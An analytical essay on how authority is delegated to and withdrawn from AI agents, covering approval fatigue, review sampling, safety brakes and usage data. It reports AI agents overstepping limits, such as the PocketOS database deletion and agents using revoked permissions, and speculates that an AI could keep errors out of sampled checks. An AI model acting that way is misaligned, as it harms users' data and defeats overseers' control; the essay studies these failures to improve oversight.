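Coding agents generate many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show careless review. If 3 in every 100 commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does a reviewer who refuses 3 in every 100 at random. The rate is even less informative when dangerous commands are rare. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches all of them approves 99.9%, while one who catches none approves 100%. A rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

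Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. In support, it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. This shows that users read some requests, but it is weak evidence that they approve prompts by reflex, since a user may reject a safe plan simply to get a different approach.

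Planting a known fault gives better evidence, and the claims office could test its clerk this way. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

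This is strong evidence that people can approve prompts without reading them. The 13.6% figure is probably lower than it would be for developers protecting their own work, because the testers were in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The decline over a session may partly reflect who the testers were, since those who clicked fastest would have reached 50 prompts soonest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier outperforms manual approval.

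### Full review, random samples and review by risk

As volume grows, the office has to choose which actions to review. For the reviewer facing 400 actions a day, suppose the office can pick out 60 risky ones, such as large payments and new types of claim, which contain 12 of the 20 faults.

| Method | Minutes a day | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 400 | 400 | 4 | 16 |
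| Review 70 at random | 280 | 2.8 | 17.2 |
| Review the 60 risky ones | 240 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Review the 60 risky ones and 10 others at random | 280 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

Random sampling finds the fewest faults but gives the best estimate of how many there are. If the office knows from planted errors that the reviewer catches 80% of faults, then finding 2.8 faults in 70 reviews implies an error rate of 5%. One day's sample is too small to rely on, but after 20 days the estimate would usually fall between 3.7% and 6.3%. The required sample stays about the same if the AI takes 4,000 actions a day instead of 400, so the office can keep using random sampling as the number of actions grows.

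The manager must then act on the estimated total of 20 faults a day. Under the weekly rule, that total leads to a large cut in the AI's authority, and repeated cuts bring the AI back towards 60 actions a day. The 2.8 faults found are below the tolerated 3, so a manager who used that number would slightly increase the AI's authority.

Choosing which decisions to review by their risk prevents more harm for the same effort. The bonus in Holstein and colleagues' experiment similarly directed people's effort to images where the AI was unsure. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The prompts in Liu and Wu's experiment instead targeted disagreements between the physician and the AI. That saves little time, because the physician must make a diagnosis before there can be a disagreement.

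Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, and the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including most commands and any access to the web, goes to a classifier. Its fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and its slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

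The trade-off was more missed dangers. The two stages together let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite that work's history.

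Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because an agent could persuasively justify a bad action, and including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching such actions. Loop B2 assumes the opposite, that requests for explanations help keep the AI's authority in check. Explanations may still help a person who has time to test them against the evidence.

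A classifier can reduce how many actions people need to review, but it cannot be held accountable for a decision. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Review by risk can miss faults in the actions it treats as routine. In the example, the 340 routine actions contain 8 faults a day, and if nobody reviews them, the loop is open for those actions. Ten random reviews a day would find about 4 routine faults a month. If a confusing new claim form raised the error rate among routine actions from 2.4% to 10%, the reviewer would find about 16 a month, and the office could move claims on that form into the risky group.

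## Safety brakes, delays and the return of authority

The manager's weekly rule cuts the claims AI's allowance slightly for each fault above the tolerated number. This works when quality changes gradually. But if the AI starts paying claims twice, the office needs a safety brake that makes a larger cut the same day.

### The four parts of a brake

A complete description of a brake covers what it measures, when it acts, how much authority it removes and how that authority comes back.

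| Part | In the claims office |
|---|---|
| Measure | Errors in a random sample of 100 of the AI's proposals each week |
| Trigger | 9 errors or more |
| Size of the cut | The AI may still propose payouts but may not pay them |
| Rule for release | The AI may pay again after a week with 3 errors or fewer |

Loop B3 in the military planning model cuts delegation when the operator's workload exceeds a safety threshold. But *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* does not specify the size of the cut or a rule for lifting it, so a reader cannot tell whether a team ever goes back to delegating after overloading its operator once.

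A total cut stops the harm fastest, but it returns all the work to people. If the AI also stops making proposals, the office gets no new evidence for deciding when to release the brake. Whoever sets the four parts must make sure the system under the brake cannot change them.

### Outside conditions and the team's own errors

Some brakes respond to conditions outside the team. For example, the office might require approval for every payout whenever the weather service issues a storm warning. This brake acts before anything goes wrong, but it does nothing if a faulty update doubles the AI's errors in fine weather. It also takes authority away from the AI during storms even if the AI handles storm claims well.

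The military model's brakes respond to the operator's workload and, too weakly, to uncertainty. They don't respond to the quality of the team's decisions, so if the AI began to make mistakes in calm conditions, it would lose authority only after those mistakes had lowered trust or shared awareness.

An error brake measures the mistakes themselves, so it works even when nobody foresaw the cause. But it acts only after some harm has happened and someone has found it. This makes it a poor defence against rare disasters. An AI agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 actions has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 without a disaster, in which case an error brake would have nothing to respond to.

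An error brake also needs a measure that does not depend on how much authority the AI has. Suppose the AI pays 80 claims a day and gets 5% wrong, or 4 a day. The office cuts its allowance to 40 claims whenever it finds 4 errors a day, and restores it when the number drops to 2. The cut halves the errors to 2, so the office restores the allowance, the errors return to 4, and the cycle repeats although the AI has not changed. The error rate stays at 5% throughout, so if the brake used the rate, cutting the allowance would not cause the office to restore it.

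### What delay does to a correction

Any correction based on results uses old information, and the older it is, the more likely the correction is to overshoot. The standard equation for this is:

change per week = −k × (deviation d weeks ago)

The deviation is the distance from the target, k is the share of the deviation that the manager corrects each week, and d is the delay in weeks.

Suppose the manager uses a gentler version of the weekly rule, which changes the allowance by 4 payments for each fault above or below 3 a day. With an error rate of 5%, the target is 60 payments a day, and every 20 payments above it produce one extra fault, so the manager corrects 4/20 of the deviation each week and k is 0.2. When the rule takes effect, the AI has been paying 80 claims a day for months.

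| Delay | k × d | Payments allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2 | Fall smoothly to 67 after 4 weeks, 63 after 8 and 61 after 12 |
| 4 weeks | 0.8 | Fall to 54 in week 9, rise to 62 in week 20, then settle near 60 |
| 8 weeks | 1.6 | Fall to 38 in week 13, rise to 83 in week 29, fall to 37 in week 45 |

With the longest delay, the AI pays more claims in week 29 than it did before the manager introduced the rule. The swings then grow by about 5% per 32-week cycle. At that rate they would take eight years to double, so the practical problem is that the allowance never settles.

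The pattern depends on k × d and changes at two values of that product. In a smooth return, the deviation shrinks like e^(−ct) for some rate c. Putting this into the equation gives c = k × e^(cd), which has a solution only if k × d is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that, the allowance overshoots, but the swings die out as long as k × d is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2, the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The manager then sees the largest excess just as the allowance passes through its target, and so makes the biggest cut when none is needed.

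With k at 0.2, the allowance returns smoothly for delays up to 1.8 weeks. Longer delays make it swing, but the swings die out for delays up to 7.9 weeks. The manager's original rule changed the allowance by 10 payments per fault, which makes k 0.5 and lowers these limits to about 0.7 and 3.1 weeks. If the manager relied on complaints that arrive six weeks late, k × d would be 3, and the allowance would soon swing between none of the claims and all of them.

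A manager who sees no improvement after a month may cut harder, which raises k and makes the swings worse. Halving k to 0.1 would make them smaller. With an eight-week delay, the allowance would then fall no lower than 54, as in the middle row of the table, though everything would take twice as long. The manager could also replace complaints with a sample that the clerk checks the same week, or keep a list of recent cuts that are too new to have affected complaints.

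These limits apply to corrections that are proportional to the deviation. A brake that removes all authority at once is simpler to analyse, because with a six-week delay it acts six weeks after the trouble starts and stays on for at least six weeks after the trouble ends.

### Separate levels for cutting and restoring authority

An all-or-nothing brake can switch often even without a delay, because measurements vary by chance. Suppose the AI's true error rate stays at 5%, and the office uses a single level to remove and restore authority. The AI loses its authority after a week with 6 or more errors in the sample of 100 and regains it after a week with 5 or fewer. About 38% of weeks would have 6 or more errors, so the AI's authority would change about 25 times a year.

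The brake described above cuts authority at 9 errors and restores it at 3, leaving it unchanged in between. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few minutes. With the same AI, authority would change about 5 times a year.

The gap delays both the removal and the return of authority. If the AI's error rate jumped to 8%, the brake with a gap would take an average of 2.5 weeks to act, rather than 1.2 weeks with a single level. After a false alarm, the AI would wait an average of four weeks for a sample good enough to release the brake. Even so, an AI with a steady 5% error rate would spend about 20% of its time without authority, compared with 38% under the single level.

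A release standard that is too high makes the cut permanent in practice, even if nobody decided to ban the AI from paying claims. If the office demanded a week without an error, an AI with a 5% error rate would meet this standard once in 169 weeks, or a little more than three years.

Cutting a machine's authority can also make the standard for restoring it impossible to meet. The machine in the earlier example, which improves with use, gets 90% of cases right in full use, but its accuracy falls to 42% after reliance on it is cut to 20%. A manager who requires 70% before restoring its authority will never restore it, although the machine would easily meet that standard if it had its authority back. Persistent distrust can have the same effect without a written rule.

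Restoring authority in steps avoids some of this. The office could let the AI pay 20 claims a day, then 40, then 60, and set a pass mark over a fixed number of cases for each step. A machine that learns from use then gets some practice before it faces the hardest test, and the office risks fewer wrong payments if it has released the brake too early.

### Three incidents from 2025 and 2026

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how, on 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which provides a platform for car rental firms to manage reservations. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the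 data, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had given the agent explicit safety rules.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, adds that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. It also explains that people who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deletions through the API took effect immediately.

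Railway recovered the data. It also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip" (Railway, 2026). The delay is a permanent limit rather than a brake, because nothing triggers or releases it. A brake would not have helped, since nobody could have noticed the error and responded in nine seconds. An undo period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. Crane received texts about failing systems straight away, but if an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the 48 hours would run out and the deletion would be final before anyone returned to work on Monday.

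The other two cases come from Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025 its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had an outage, which lasted 13 hours according to Tech Brew (2026). CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the outage affected one service, for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that a misconfigured role, not AI, caused it. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

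The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can delete an environment only if someone has given it the permissions to do so. At PocketOS, too, the agent had more authority than its owner realised. A manager can't plan a sensible cut to a machine's authority without knowing what the machine can do.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. NDTV, summarising internal documents reported by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change in an approval tool, get two people to review it and make sure it passed automated checks. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible for 120,000 lost orders on 2 March, and 6.3 million orders were lost on 5 March after a change that had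 bypassed the formal approval process.

Accounts differ on how much of this was a response to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document for an internal meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the same newspaper's report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and none involved AI-written code. The denial conflicts with the reported approval rule, but not necessarily with the 90-day reset, which covered changes to critical systems whether or not anyone had used AI.

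In the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Cutting the tool's permissions would not have prevented this, because the tool only gave advice. The problem was that the engineer relied on it, and a second reviewer might have caught the error.

| Case | Cause of the change | New restriction | Rule for release |
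|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | One deletion | Programs can no longer delete data at once | None |
| Amazon's cloud, December 2025 | One outage | Access to production systems needs peer review | None stated |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026, as reported | Several outages | Changes to critical systems need two reviewers | After 90 days |

All three restrictions apply to people as well as to AI, so evidence that the AI had improved would not alone justify lifting them. The only rule for lifting them is an end date. This prevents a temporary cut from becoming permanent through neglect, but authority returns whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. Ninety days without a serious outage would also be weak evidence of a fix. If serious outages happened at random, once every 90 days on average, 37% of 90-day periods would have none even without any improvement.

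The reports on the reset were published in March, before the 90 days were over, so they cannot show whether Amazon lifted it on time. In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that new guidelines for the company's engineers put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use. The guidelines give engineers less reason to use AI for its own sake, but they do not change what the tools are allowed to do.

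### When the delegate responds to the rule

The calculations above assume that the AI behaves the same way whatever the rule is. A delegate who knows the rule may behave well to keep or gain authority. Economists study this in models of repeated delegation, most of them written with employees in mind.

*The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014) models a firm whose owner decides in each period whether to choose a safe project or let an employee choose. The owner and the employee prefer different projects. The owner's favourite is only sometimes available, and only the employee can see when it is. If the employee picks their own favourite, the owner therefore cannot tell whether they were disloyal or had no alternative.

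| Project | Owner gets | Employee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's favourite | 10 | 2 |
| Safe project | 4 | 4 |
| Employee's favourite | 2 | 10 |

In a single period, the employee would always choose the 10, so the owner would never delegate. Over many periods, the owner can reward good choices with more freedom later. The owner keeps a score, u, which is the average payoff per period that the employee can expect from then on. If each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the score changes as follows:

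after the owner's favourite: new u = (u − 0.1 × 2) / 0.9

after the employee's favourite: new u = (u − 0.1 × 10) / 0.9

If the score u is 6, choosing the owner's favourite raises it to 6.44, and choosing the employee's favourite lowers it to 5.56. Six choices of the owner's favourite in a row raise it to 9.5. Above 9.2, the owner draws lots to decide whether to give the employee permanent freedom. Four choices of the employee's favourite in a row lower the score to 3.9, which is less than the safe project is worth to the employee, and the owner then takes back all decisions or ends the relationship. If the owner's favourite is available half the time, a completely loyal employee has at least a 1 in 16 chance of losing all authority within four periods through bad luck.

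Li and colleagues prove that under the best arrangement for the owner, delegation always ends in one of these permanent states, whereas under a brake with a release level authority can go back and forth. Freedom and withdrawal both reduce the owner's payoff, but the prospect of either motivates the employee without reducing it. The owner therefore postpones both for as long as possible, then makes whichever one occurs permanent. In the example, the owner gets 4 per period after withdrawing authority but only 2 after rewarding a good record, because the employee no longer has a reason to choose the owner's favourite project. Two identical firms can end up in different states solely because different projects were available early on. In a later version of the work, *Power Dynamics in Organizations*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) use the model to explain why similar firms organise themselves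 differently.

Other assumptions lead to different outcomes. In *Repeated Delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) study an agent who wants to fund every project, good or bad. In each period the principal, the person who delegates, either freezes funding or lets the agent decide. The principal rewards restraint now by tolerating some bad projects later, but cannot promise to keep doing so indefinitely. In the best equilibria, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. In *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, Wenhao Li (2023) reaches the opposite result for a single project. The principal limits the agent's options in each period but cannot commit to future limits, and the agent can wait instead of choosing. If the agent is patient enough, the principal gives it full discretion.

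These results apply to AI only if their assumptions do, and some assumptions fit better than others. One that fits well is that the owner is unsure what else the employee could have done. For example, a manager who finds that an AI agent has deleted a file often can't tell whether a safer fix was available.

The conflict of interest fits some cases. Cursor's Composer agent learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions because its training rewarded this, so an AI can respond to a rule in ways its makers don't want. The PocketOS deletion looks different because, in Abdelwahab's account, the agent wrongly judged deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Promising an agent more authority later does not prevent that kind of mistake, but a token with narrower permissions would have prevented this one.

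The incentives in these models also work only if the delegate values future authority. An employee stays with a firm for years and remembers its promises, but an AI agent may keep no memory between tasks, and its developer may replace it within months. If training rewarded an AI for keeping its authority, the AI might act as though it valued that authority. But it could earn the same reward by keeping errors out of the weekly sample instead of making fewer, so the office would need to choose samples that the AI could not predict.

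Unlike the owner in these models, developers can retrain the delegate to change what it tends to choose. They can also rerun an AI on a copy of the same case to find out what else it might have done. This brings their situation closer to a version of the model by Li and colleagues in which the owner can see which projects are available. In that version, if the employee cares enough about the future, the owner keeps delegating, the employee chooses the owner's favourite project whenever possible, and neither bad luck nor a good record leads to a permanent change in authority.

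## What records of deployed agents show about authority over time

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, which is too short for authority to build up. Companies that sell AI agents have records covering months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from the coding agent Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API data they could see only separate actions, such as running a command or sending an email. For privacy reasons they could not inspect the data by hand, so they had Claude classify it.

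| Measure | Group | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | Users, by experience | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Users, by experience | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns | All users, October 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Human interventions per session | Anthropic's staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

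A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The "longest turns" are those at the 99.9th percentile, which only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter again, while the number of users doubled within weeks. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled as interventions fell.

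### Two loops at different speeds

The rise in automatic approval fits a reinforcing loop. Good results raise users' trust in an agent, which makes them more likely to approve its actions automatically. The agent then gets more done because it doesn't have to wait for approval, and if its work is sound, users see more good results.

The rise in interruptions fits a balancing loop. With automatic approval, the agent gets further before anyone checks its work, so more can go wrong (plus). Users then interrupt more often (plus), and each interruption reduces how much the agent does alone (minus).

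Both loops can run at once because they work at different speeds. The first changes a setting over hundreds of sessions, while the second stops a single turn within minutes without changing the setting. The second may support the first by stopping errors before they do damage, since the picture-memory experiment suggests that people lose less trust over harmless errors. The staff figures are also consistent with both loops running at once, because an agent that succeeds more often needs fewer corrections.

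Anthropic similarly interprets the customer data as showing that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. But not every interruption is a correction. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

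Experienced users may also be no more watchful than beginners. Suppose everyone interrupts 1% of turns when approving actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If 20% of turns run automatically, users interrupt 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of all turns. If 40% run automatically, they interrupt 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. Greater use of automatic approval could therefore explain the whole rise. Comparing beginners and experienced users within each setting would show whether it does.

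### Other explanations for the same trends

None of these records measures trust, and several other processes could produce the same figures.

**Cautious users may leave.** Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed their behaviour. The users in Anthropic's comparison had all signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged almost five a day, so these were not typical users.

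Later data suggest that novices give up more easily than other users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who abandon sessions may also abandon the product, though the two are not the same.

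Whole organisations also drop out of records of continuing use when they stop their agent projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes an industry survey in which about 30% of pilot projects with AI agents had ended or stopped indefinitely.

**Users may change a setting they never liked.** Claude Code originally required approval for each action. Some users probably wanted automatic approval from the start and took a while to find it, so their switch isn't evidence about the agent's results. Users can also grant authority without turning on full automatic approval. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's data, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules for permitting commands by June 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched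 off.

**Tasks may change.** People who take on harder work may approve fewer steps even if their trust stays the same. On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. The work did change over the seven months of the later data, as the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% and the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated market value of an average session's work rose 27%.

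In the later study, each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions by Claude, and each prompt from an expert set off about 12, or 140% more. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert compound to about 41%, so differences in the work, the user's job and the model seem to account for most of the gap. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which a newcomer to Claude Code can have. The study cannot follow people as they gain experience with the agent, because its sample has fewer than two sessions per person.

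Users with 750 sessions reached that number late in the period, when newer models were available, so experience and model quality rose together. Better models could also explain both the staff's higher success rate and their fewer interventions, even if neither affected the other.

Anthropic argues that better models are not the only cause of longer turns, because the longest turns grew smoothly, with no jump at each model release. But trust builds gradually, so the growth could be smooth even if better models caused all of it.

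A second set of records does show a jump in turn length. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software analytics, tracked Claude Code turns at the company's customers in spring 2026. The longest turns stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes with the Opus 4.6 model. With the newly released Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes and then settled near 90. Early users may have been testing the new model's limits. The jump may also reflect a few unusual turns, since the measure covers only the top 0.1%. Some long turns consisted largely of waiting for other software.

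Jellyfish Research also found low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of ordinary ones. This adds little, because Jellyfish defines a turn as ending as soon as the user types something, so a turn can become long only if the user types nothing.

### Surveys in which use rises and trust falls

Surveys can measure trust directly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools grew from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

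Use rose while trust fell, so trust was not the main cause of use. Something else must have pushed use up, perhaps better tools or pressure from employers. More use may also have lowered trust by showing people more errors. In that case, only half of a balancing loop was working, because lower trust did not reduce use.

New users who trusted the tools less than early enthusiasts did could also have lowered the share of users who trust them, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Suppose only users answered the trust question. Of every 100 developers, 62 used the tools in 2024, and about 27 of those users (43%) trusted them. If 17 more developers started using the tools in 2025 and none of them trusted the tools, the share would be 27 out of 79, or 34%. That is already above the observed 33%, and any new user who did trust the tools would raise it further, so some earlier users probably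 lost trust as well.

It would be wrong to extend this decline to 2026. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, which the company describes as a huge increase. But it had reworded the question:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
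| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

A developer who always checks the output might have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their mind. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the survey's question about use also changed, and that its respondents are volunteers, who may not represent developers in general.

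More frequent users have a better opinion of AI in both of Stack Overflow's 2026 surveys that compare users by how often they use it. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports favourable views among 71% of daily users and 62% of respondents overall. In *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether trust increases use, use increases trust, or both.

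Developers also give AI more authority over some tasks than others. Among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This difference fits the most popular answer about trust, since people can test familiar code before anyone depends on it.

### Authority granted and authority exercised

The length of a turn measures what an agent does, which can be less than the user's approval setting permits. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Turns can therefore be short even when the user has granted full authority.

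Agents can also exceed the authority users give them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 286 simulated tasks, developed from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Each task specifies what counts as completing it and which actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user wants help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there has exceeded its authority, even if it then finds the right solution.

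The simulated computer did not block forbidden actions, because the researchers wanted to see whether agents would hold back by themselves. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent took an action it had no permission for. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made no overall difference to it.

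Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations in which agents were known to overstep. Ordinary work may contain far fewer of these situations, so the data do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so agents may also have overstepped in other ways.

The most important finding for the feedback loops is that agents exceeded their authority about as often in runs they completed (19.1%) as in runs they didn't. A manager who raises an agent's authority whenever it completes its tasks will therefore learn nothing about whether it stays within its limits. Managers can't rely on harm to reveal overstepping either, because agents overstepped about as often in tasks where doing so caused no direct harm. Review can act as a balancing loop only if reviewers check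 the agent's actions as well as its results.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. The simulated user always answered and always refused forbidden proposals, but a busy person might not. Agents also decided whether to ask, so more careful agents may have been both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

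The timing of an agent's permission check can matter as much as whether it checks. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents doing office work, agents read something before acting in more than 99% of runs. Yet in 32.8% of the runs where the action was not permitted, the agent did harm before it had enough evidence about its permission. The rates were 7.2% for Astra and 9.7% for Sol, two models that usually looked up the policy first.

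Cutting an agent's authority may not stop the agent from exercising it. *CoSec* (2026) changed agents' permissions during a test and classified 795 of the resulting security failures. In 19.4% of them the agent kept using a permission it had lost, and in 29.9% it carried on with memories, jobs or transactions from before the change. A safety brake in the claims office would have to cancel payments already in progress as well as forbid new ones. Conversely, many organisations in the survey described by Infosecurity Magazine had stopped using an agent but left it with working credentials.

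Field data on overstepping are scarcer. In a collection of failures reported by users, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 7.5% as actions outside the task, 4.2% as risky steps taken without asking, and only 1.2% as unnecessary requests for permission. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often runs go wrong. Anthropic's own records come closer to measuring that. Wallstreetcn reports that the company re-examined sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found seriously harmful actions that the user had not clearly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier screens the agent's actions. Users chose the mode themselves, and flagged sessions are riskier than average, so neither figure is a general rate.

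### Experiments that could identify a loop

To show that a feedback loop exists, researchers have to change one variable and measure how much its effects on the other variables feed back to it. Usage records rarely allow this because users choose their own settings, models and tasks.

A company could estimate the loop gain by assigning authority at random. Suppose it gives half of its new users automatic approval for a month, makes the other half approve each action, and then requires everyone to choose a setting. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second choose automatic approval, an initial difference of 100 percentage points has produced a later difference of 20, which suggests a loop gain of 0.2. Without the required choice, people who never touch their settings would look like people who trust the agent. The calculation also has to include users who leave, or the comparison will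 have the same problem as the usage records.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a small experiment that already varies authority. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day under different permission rules. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. Because the actions followed a script, the experiment can test how rules affect supervision, but not how the results of supervision change the authority people grant next.

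Claude Code's change of default settings offers a rough substitute for random assignment. Vonk (2026) explains in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August 2026, while business customers on other plans still had to switch it on. Researchers could compare how interruptions and later settings changed in the two groups. But the groups use the agent for different work, and Anthropic had stopped charging the first group for the classifier a week earlier. Auto mode also both grants authority and adds a safety check, so the comparison could not separate their effects.

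Random assignment alone would not show that users keep automatic approval because of the agent's results. They might keep it because it is convenient or because they have got used to it. To test this, the company could send half of each group a weekly summary of the agent's successes and errors. If the gap between the groups' choices is 20 points with the summary and 15 without it, the results in the summary account for 5 points. If the gap is smaller with the summary, the results are reducing the effect of the assignment. Somebody would still have to correct serious errors for users who don't receive the summary.

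Following the same users through a model update would help separate trust from the machine's ability, which an update can improve overnight. If trust responds to experience, automatic approval should rise over the following weeks, and faster among people who use the new model more. An immediate jump would suggest that users were reacting to the announcement. The comparison should cover similar tasks before and after the update and include a short question about trust. Giving the new model to a random half of users first would strengthen the comparison, because people who choose to switch earliest are probably the most enthusiastic.

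These experiments would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 45% of users choosing automatic approval. The maker of a popular coding agent could easily find that many, but most offices have too few staff. An office could instead change the AI's authority from month to month for the same clerks, but trust built up in one month would carry over into the next.

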